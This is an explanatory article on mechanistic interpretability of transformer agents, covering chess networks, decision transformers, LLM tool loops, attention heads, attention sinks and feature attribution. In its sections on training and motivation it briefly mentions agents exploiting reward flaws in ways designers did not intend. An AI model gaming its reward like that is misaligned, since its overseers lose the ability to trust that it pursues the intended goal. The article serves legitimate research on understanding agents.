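# Mechanistic interpretability of transformer agents: what attention heads and training dynamics can show

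## What a transformer agent is and where its computation can be observed

Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what computation it carries out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. A transformer is the network design behind today's large language models, and a transformer agent is a transformer whose outputs are actions, such as a chess move, a step across a grid, or a command typed into a computer.

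Researchers look inside such agents in two ways. Some study a finished agent's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one place in the input to another, to learn how the agent picks an action. Others save copies of the network throughout training and study them to learn, for example, when a given head developed its function and how the agent behaved before then.

### Three kinds of agent

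The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network picks a move in a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through all its layers, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its input is the board, split into 64 tokens (the units of a transformer's input), one per square. Its output is a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move. The score behind each probability depends only on the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

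Leela is a family of networks. Jenner and colleagues used one with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same design in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and report 24 attention heads per layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer network in the family, BT4, which has 32 heads per layer. Leela's networks normally receive past board positions along with the current one. For some experiments, researchers use a copy fine-tuned to take only the current board, because a single board is simpler to alter in a controlled way (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025).

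A decision transformer, introduced in *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), learns from recorded episodes, each of which is one run of an agent through its task. Each timestep $t$ contributes three tokens, in order: the reward still to come, $\hat R_t$, the state or observation, and the action. The reward still to come is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode, $\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. The network learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. During training, $\hat R_t$ is computed from the record. When the agent acts for itself, the user sets a target reward as the starting value, and after each step the program subtracts the reward the agent just received.

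Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the shortest path through a graph, where the reward is −1 for every step spent away from the goal. From a node three steps away, the shortest route has $\hat R$ values of −3, −2, −1 and 0. A target of −3 at that node corresponds to the shortest route, and a target of −10 corresponds to a detour. The same network can therefore play well or badly depending on the target, which makes the target convenient to vary in experiments, as researchers have done with a small decision transformer named MemoryDT.

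The third kind is a language model acting in a loop. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the short definition: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop." The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this goes in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex:

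1. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and the prompt becomes a sequence of tokens.
2. The model generates new tokens. These amount either to a final message or to a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder.
3. If it's a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.
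4. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

The prompt grows with every round. When it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so a late action may depend on a condensed version of early events. Some of the text the model generates is reasoning and has no outside effect. *ReAct* (2022), an early design for such agents, distinguished "thoughts", which do not affect the environment or return an observation, from actions, which do both.

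| | Leela's policy network | Decision transformer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | a board square | a target reward, an observation or an action | a piece of text |
| Positions a head can draw on | all 64 squares | the current one and earlier ones | the current one and earlier ones |
| One action | a chess move | one step in the task | a tool call, often many tokens long |
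| Forward passes per action | one | one | one for each token generated |

The difference in the last row matters a lot in practice. Leela computed each move in one pass over 64 positions, whereas a language-model agent's decision to delete a file may have formed over hundreds of passes, some of them many tool calls earlier.

### Tokens, layers and the attention head

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues used). The residual stream at the token's position starts as this vector. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel through which an early layer can pass information to a much later one.

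Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads that run in parallel and, in a standard transformer, are the only components that move information between positions. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so even a complete account of the heads would leave much of the network unexplained.

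Here is what one head adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, usually much shorter, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. The weights $A_{ij}$ set how much each position counts. Together they make up the attention pattern, and for each $i$ they sum to one. So the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, put into a form that the stream can take. The weights come from a second formula:

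$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Position $i$ has a query, $W_Q x_i$, and every position $j$ has a key, $W_K x_j$. The better a key matches the query, the higher its score. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector, keeps them in a range that suits training, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights. For example, if three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Decision transformers and language models set the weights on later positions to zero because the network has to predict those tokens.

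The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines which positions a head attends to. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from those positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment that leaves out MLPs and normalisation. If we run the network once, record every attention pattern the QK circuits produce, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the output is a linear function of the input tokens.

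Real agents differ from this picture in some ways. Leela's network rescales the stream after each addition, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, so its contents are no longer a simple sum. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, since built into Leela, that adds a bias to each head's scores before the softmax. The network computes this bias from a compressed summary of the whole board, so queries and keys only partly explain why one square attends to another.

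### An induction head, step by step

The best-known example of heads working together is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This pattern is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which a model with induction heads tends to continue with "sat on the mat".

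If each word and the full stop count as one token, "cat" is at positions 2 and 9 and the first "sat" is at position 3. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies some information about each token into the position after it. The stream at position 3 then encodes both that the current token is "sat" and that the previous token was "cat".

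In the later layer, the induction head at position 9 forms a query from the current token, "cat". Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 3 matches the query, so the QK circuit puts most of the attention there. The OV circuit copies the token at that position, "sat", which makes it more likely to be the next token. Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps lead to "on" and then to the rest of the phrase. If the current token has not occurred before, the head typically attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

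A one-layer transformer can't do this, because the second head depends on the first head's output. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses the usual names for the two steps, prefix matching and copying. Olsson and colleagues test whether a head is an induction head by running it on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Nothing in English makes one random token likely to follow another, so a head that still makes the right token more likely must be using the repetition.

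### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Researchers use four basic tools to study what a network computes. All four work on activations, the numbers the network produces while processing a particular input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations, such as the best chess move two turns ahead. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In ablation, researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative such as its average, to see what depends on it. The component can be a whole head or a single attention weight.

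Activation patching uses two runs of the network, say one on a chess position and one on the same position with a pawn removed. The researcher inserts one activation from the altered run into the original run and lets the network finish. If the preferred move changes, that activation carries information the choice depends on. Steering changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations, such as one associated with cautious play.

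### How an agent comes by its weights

A network's weights, the entries of matrices such as $W_Q$ and $W_V$, typically start out random. Training runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the outputs are bad), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The path that the weights follow is the training trajectory. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point along it, and researchers can probe, ablate or patch it like a finished network. Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of checkpoints for each design they trained. The local learning coefficient measures the shape of the loss around a checkpoint.

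What a network learns depends on where the loss comes from. In next-token prediction, the right answer is the token that came next in the training text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Imitation, or behaviour cloning, applies the same idea to actions by treating whatever the recorded player did as the right answer. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3, a set of chess networks, this way on human blitz games from Lichess, with both players' ratings as an extra input. A blunder in the record counts as a correct answer, which suits a model of how people play. A decision transformer is also an imitator, with the target reward as an extra input. Chen and colleagues compared it with a plain behaviour-cloning agent, which they made by removing the target reward.

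Learning from reward, or reinforcement learning, has no answer key. The agent tries actions, the environment returns rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$g = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An imitator can pick up only what is in its records, while an agent that learns from reward may hit on behaviour that nobody demonstrated, including ways of collecting reward that its designers didn't intend.

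An imitator's training data usually stay the same throughout training. An agent that learns from its own attempts produces its own data, and as it improves, it reaches new situations. If checkpoints show a new head appearing halfway through training, the cause may be a change in the agent's experience rather than anything about how transformers learn.

Many agents mix these methods. Leela generates its training games by playing itself, using search to choose moves. The policy part of the network then learns to match how often the search visited each move, and a separate output learns to predict the result of the game. Matching the visit counts is formally imitation, but the player being imitated is the network combined with search, which is stronger than the network alone, and the search uses predictions of who will win. Language-model agents commonly start with next-token prediction on a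 huge body of text, then learn to imitate worked examples, and finish with training on reward.

### Why look inside at all

One reason is that an agent's behaviour often doesn't show what its goal is. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph trained a small decision transformer on a grid where the agent must avoid moving obstacles and reach a green square that stays in the same place. An agent that heads for green and an agent that heads for that location would behave the same way in every test on that grid until somebody moved the square. That test is easy to run on a grid, but if an agent has access to a company's servers, it would be better to know its goal beforehand. Joseph hoped that studying circuits in small models that imitate goal-directed behaviour could reveal something relevant to keeping AI systems aligned with what people want.

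Failures in unfamiliar situations raise a similar problem. Jenner and colleagues asked whether a strong chess network works out future moves or relies on a large collection of rules of thumb. Both could produce excellent moves in ordinary positions, but rules of thumb are more likely to fail in a position unlike any in training. Even a network that does look ahead might not act on the result, so Sandmann and colleagues asked whether an algorithm present inside a network determines what the network does.

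Olsson and colleagues were interested in training history partly because, they note, some abilities appear abruptly during training, and unwanted behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, could do the same. A more practical reason was that large models are very hard to take apart piece by piece, so they borrowed an approach from neuroscientists, who learn about a brain region partly by following how it develops.

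## Reading an attention pattern and what it leaves out

The attention pattern is the easiest part of a head to look at. It is a grid of weights, the $A_{ij}$ from the formula for a head's output, and any plotting tool can turn it into a heat map. Researchers usually go about it like this:

1. Choose inputs. For an agent, these might be some episodes that contain the behaviour of interest and some that don't.
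2. Run the network on them and plot each head's weights, with one row for each position that attends and one column for each position it can attend to.
3. Look for regularities that hold across inputs. A stripe just below the main diagonal means that every position attends to the one before it. A vertical stripe means that many positions attend to the same token.
4. Write down a hypothesis about what the head does, specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

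The choice of inputs matters because some heads are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things in different contexts. A handful of similar inputs may show only one of a head's functions.

### Heat maps of an agent playing Doom

In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) read patterns this way in agents that play scenarios from the shooter game Doom. In one scenario, the agent moves down a corridor past enemies and decides on turning, walking, sidestepping and attacking at once at every step. A standard decision transformer would combine these four choices into one action token. Moodley and colleagues gave each choice its own token, so a heat map can show attacking separately from turning.

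Moodley and colleagues recorded the attention weights during an episode and plotted them. In two heads, later tokens attended strongly to the state at step 21, where the agent was firing at an enemy. These included the attack tokens of steps 31 and 32, at about the time an enemy came into range again and the agent fired. The researchers suggest that the earlier firing state influenced the later firing action. In a second scenario, a maze, several heads in layer 6 linked the actions the agent took while turning a corner.

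That hypothesis is reasonable, but the token order counts against part of it. This network computes its four choices from the state token, and the action tokens enter the sequence afterwards. By the time the attack token of step 31 attends to step 21, the agent has already decided whether to fire at step 31. The attention weight could still affect later decisions, as could the weights from later state tokens. Testing this would require changing the heads, and the study only plots them.

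### Weight times value

An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives each position, but the head's output also depends on the value vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, even though the heat map shows it with only one-ninth of the weight.

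*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes plotting the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j \rVert$, instead of the weight $A_{ij}$. The two measures can differ in practice. In the language model GPT-2, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors than tokens that receive a lot.

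A long contribution can still have little effect. Another long contribution that points in the opposite direction can cancel it, and later layers may not use what the head writes.

### Attention sinks

A head's weights have to sum to one, so it always attends to something. When the input contains nothing relevant to a head, the head often puts most of its weight on a single token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. The induction head does this when the current token has not occurred before.

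A sink works because its value vector is short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the short derivation. If $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert o_i \rVert \le \sum_j A_{ij}\, \lVert v_j \rVert$$

so a head that puts most of its weight on short vectors writes very little, and the residual stream passes through almost unchanged. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured this across several models and found that the sink's value vector is three to ten times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

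*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that, if we treat the sink's value vector as exactly zero, the head's output equals what it would have been with no sink, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. With a weight of 0.95 on the sink, the output is a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. A bright first column on a heat map may therefore be better evidence of whether the head is active than of anything about the first token.

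*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how some tokens become sinks. A few entries in their residual streams hold enormous values, sometimes in the thousands. The network normalises the stream before each attention block, which shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing. The resulting vector is nearly the same whatever the token was, so heads have a target that hardly changes from one text to the next.

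However, a sink can still affect a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that sink vectors tend to point against those of meaningful tokens, so they can cancel part of the output. Suppose the meaningful tokens together supply a vector of length 1, and the sink supplies one of length 0.2 in exactly the opposite direction. The output is then zero when the sink has about 0.83 of the weight, and it grows again as the sink takes more. Measurements on real heads show the same pattern, with the smallest output at a sink weight well below one. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that when most positions attend to the sink, its short vector still acts as a shared bias on all their outputs.

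Attention sinks make a decision transformer's patterns especially hard to read, because its first token is a target reward. Heavy attention to that token could mean the head is using the target or is inactive at that step. Multiplying the attention weights by the value vectors is a quick first check.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined whether attention weights explain a network's output. It studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction.

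For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On movie reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was about 0.37 with a recurrent network and about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the lower agreement, since each word's vector can contain information from all the others, so attending to a word's position is different from using that word. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer, although they didn't test transformers.

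For the second test, they altered the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model weighted the word "waste" heavily. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. Such alternatives were common across their datasets. One exception was diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the positive cases and moving weight away from them changed the output.

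Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the first test but objecting to the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text. A 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it's no surprise that a different set of weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

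Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the model to weight all words equally. This barely lowered its score on two news datasets, so those datasets couldn't be used to determine whether attention explains anything. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much that alone changes the weights. The weights varied a lot on the negative diabetes cases, which made the hand-altered weights there look less remarkable.

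Next they trained a second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights could not diverge as far as when Jain and Wallace altered them separately for each text. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and trained it to make the same predictions. The table shows its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

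| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Movie-review sentences | Full movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of movie reviews. On diabetes, they did better than equal weights but much worse than the original weights. They did well on anaemia, probably because they had stayed closer to the original weights.

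Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply showed that trained attention weights are far from arbitrary, but it also confirmed that models with quite different attention weights can make the same predictions. They concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation requires a faithful explanation, and they too advised caution about treating attention as one.

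Later studies found limits to how freely the weights can vary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that adversaries are less successful against models that also learn to predict masked words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the adversary method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some changes to the weights cancel out in the weighted sum, so they can't affect the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removed the part of the weights that cancels out and found that differences in what remained went with different predictions.

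### Matching brackets without a visible stack

The results so far concern models with one attention layer. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in transformers, using a task simple enough for proofs. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly matched brackets of several types, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. The network has to predict the next bracket. The textbook method uses a stack, a list in which each opening bracket goes on top and each closing bracket removes the one it matches. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. An easily readable attention head would find the same bracket by attending to the last one still open, and earlier researchers had reported heads that look like this.

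Wen and colleagues asked what a two-layer transformer needs in order to solve the task. They assumed that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and its depth, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Adding a matched pair such as "()" earlier in the string doesn't change which closing bracket is allowed next.
2. In the second layer, each such pair adds some vector $S$ to the sum that the head computes. With $\beta$ copies of the pair, the sum is $v + \beta S$, where $v$ comes from the rest of the string.
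3. The network then rescales this sum to a fixed length, giving $(v + \beta S)/\lVert v + \beta S \rVert$. If $S$ isn't zero, a large $\beta$ drowns out $v$.
4. But $v$ contains the information about which bracket is still open. A network that is right for strings of every length must therefore have $S = 0$.

So the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner have to cancel. This means the gap between their attention scores must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It does not require attending to the last open bracket.

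A head that gives every position the same weight can still satisfy this condition. Suppose the value vector of "(" at a given depth is $b$, and that of the matching ")" is $-b$. In the string "[()", the round brackets cancel and leave only the vector for "[", from which the MLP can compute that "]" is the closing bracket allowed next. The matching happens in the value vectors, so the attention heat map is uniform and doesn't show it. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention weights fixed to be uniform, and the models reached over 99% accuracy.

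A proof that such solutions exist doesn't show that ordinary training finds them, so Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with unconstrained attention on strings shorter than 28 brackets. All of the networks predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also changed with the random starting weights. Across 40 starts, the average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple form, the average difference fell to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on how constrained the network is.

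However, these networks had not fully learned the rule. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and adding a training term that pushed them towards balance improved their accuracy. Some of the untidy patterns may therefore come from imperfect solutions.

Tidy attention patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy its input, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require tracking where brackets close, because each token is already in the residual stream at its own position, but someone looking at the heat map might have concluded that the network was tracking this.

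Wen and colleagues direct this argument at methods that examine one component at a time, and they note that it does not contradict work on whole circuits. Researchers can still work out how a particular network combines its attention patterns, value vectors and MLPs, and have since described a bracket-matching circuit in the language model Pythia-1B.

### What patterns are good for

Attention patterns are still an easy source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from plotting heads to intervening on them, and it still recommends plots for deciding what to test. A network with hundreds of heads has too many to examine each in detail.

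Attention patterns can also help predict a model's mistakes, even when no one knows what the heads do. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated the patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as images. They trained a masked autoencoder, a vision network that learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, on 72 million of them. They first put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale so that the few tokens with most of the weight would not dominate.

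Katzy and colleagues then grouped each head's patterns into clusters and trained a classifier to predict, from the clusters alone, whether StarCoder2 had completed a piece of Java code correctly. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and 60% on variable names, text strings and true-or-false values, about the same as on randomly chosen code. It did best at predicting whether the model had ended a line correctly, scoring just over 70% for the largest model. The patterns therefore contain some information about errors, but far too little to catch them reliably. Katzy and colleagues describe the method as a way to find patterns, not explain them, and suggest using it to pick out heads for closer study.

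*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes produces a word that its instructions forbid, and found little difference in average attention between failure and compliance. As the model chose its next word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, whereas Katzy and colleagues gave their classifier each head separately, so averaging could have hidden a difference in a few heads. An instruction to an agent not to delete files has the same form, and a heat map showing that the agent attended to it would be weak evidence that the agent will obey.

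## Finding out what an attention head computes

A heat map shows where a head attends, but not why it attends there or what it writes as a result. To find that out, researchers usually work in three steps:

1. Split the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of properties, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. This is QK attribution.
2. Split the head's output into what it picks up at the attended position and what it writes. This is OV attribution.
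3. Turn the result into a description of the head, and test that description on the full range of the model's training data, not only on the prompts that suggested it.

### Same pattern, opposite effects

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Suppose that, before a certain head acts, the model's score for "love" is 3 and its score for "war" is 2. If we ignore all other words, the softmax gives "love" a probability of 0.73. The head puts weight 0.9 on the earlier "love", and the attention heat map looks the same whether the head's OV circuit copies that word or suppresses it. If it copies, so that full attention would add 2 to the score for "love", the head adds 1.8 and the probability of "love" rises to 0.94. If it suppresses, so that full attention would subtract 2, the head subtracts 1.8 and the probability falls to 0.31, which makes "war" the more likely word.

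In the language model GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) suppresses in this way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out the mechanism in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and its output lowers the word's score.

They read much of this directly from the weights. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens whose scores fell the most. For 95.72%, a query encoding a prediction of the token matched the token's own key better than any other key. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token as an input, so the head responds to what the model is about to predict, not just to repeated words.

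Next they tested the description on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They removed everything L10H7 does except the mechanism they had described, and compared the damage with that from removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{all removed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from their normal values. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head attends kept 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes kept 81.1%, so most of the effect missing from the description is in the head's output.

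Earlier researchers had tested such heads on narrow tasks and found that they made the model less likely to give the right answer. On ordinary text, however, L10H7 improves the model's predictions by suppressing words that have just appeared, which the model would often wrongly predict again. McDougall and colleagues still could not say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

### Splitting scores and outputs into features

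Copy suppression is easy to describe because it concerns individual tokens. Many heads respond to more abstract properties, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents one such property. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions. It approximates each residual-stream vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, $x_i \approx \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a$, where $f_a(x_i)$ is how active feature $a$ is at position $i$ and $d_a$ is the feature's direction.

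Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, put this sum into the formula for the attention score. Leaving out the scaling, the bias terms and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, the score becomes

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\,(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

Each term belongs to one query feature and one key feature. If the query feature has activity 2, the key feature has activity 3 and their directions match with strength 0.5 inside this head, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Another pair might subtract 1. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs affect the score most.

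The output splits in a similar way. With the attention weight held fixed, feature $b$ at position $j$ contributes

$$A_{ij}\, f_b(x_j)\; u_c\cdot(W_O W_V d_b)$$

to an output feature with direction $u_c$. A copying head has large positive terms that link "the token here is X" to "say X". In a suppressing head, those terms are negative.

Kamath and colleagues tried QK attribution on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The heads responsible combined a general tendency to attend to names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in only those heads, the model produced generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

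Often several pairs of query and key features matter at once. For "Aunt Mary Sue", a query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for "the token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle feature on the query side matched the same feature on the key side. The cross terms were weak, so the two pairs contributed separately to the attention on the same token.

QK attribution also explained a result that had puzzled researchers when they treated attention patterns as fixed. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on mostly the same features at the word "banana", but different heads carried them. In one group of heads, the pair banana and yellow raised the attention score and the pair banana and red lowered it, while in the other group the effects were reversed. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the queries of these heads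 was enough to flip the answer. The same heads also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

All of these examples start from a prompt, which can give a narrow view of a head. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) started from the heads instead, and studied four of them in Claude Haiku 3.5. They used HeadVis, an interactive tool from Anthropic that shows a head's attention across a broad dataset and computes QK and OV attributions, using a dictionary of 10 million features.

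One fuzzy induction head finds rhymes as well as exact repeats. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head, so the fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit. Other heads of this kind match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". A standard score for induction heads misses this behaviour because it counts only exact repeats.

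Earlier research at Anthropic identified one attention head as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text. To do this, the head attends from one line break to the previous one. On a wider dataset, it also joins the pieces of long words and years. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

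Luger and colleagues also checked whether these behaviours differ inside the head. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. All three sets separated into clusters that matched the behaviours. They treat this as only suggestive, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. The clusters and the readable patterns together made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

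In examples with years, the attributions paired "1" with the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers changed just the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Each attribution explains a single example, so even many convincing attributions can fail to show where a rule stops applying.

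Kamath and colleagues had found heads that help answer multiple-choice questions by matching a query feature for "about to answer" with a key feature for "correct answer". In HeadVis, none of the strongest examples for one such head were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed a single cloud of points, and its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what it does.

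The attributions were more useful. They showed that in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the answer-selection head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The features were different each time. The "correct answer" feature is nearly at right angles to other features for relevant content in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. In the line-width head, by contrast, the closest matches for a year feature were all features about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head performs one general operation, but they have examined only a handful of examples this way.

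The **same-set suppression head** attends mostly between the names of places, and sometimes those of people and sports teams. It tends to link a place with things that don't belong to it. In a list of countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only one that isn't European. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

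The head's weights cause this by giving a country's own cities lower attention scores than foreign cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for its own cities and close to zero for foreign cities.

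Ordinary text was harder to explain. In one example, the same-set suppression head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The suppression head matched those features with the Ivory Coast feature in its query.

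An ordinary induction head depends on an earlier head in the same way. A heat map would show only the word "a", not the Zambian features at that position.

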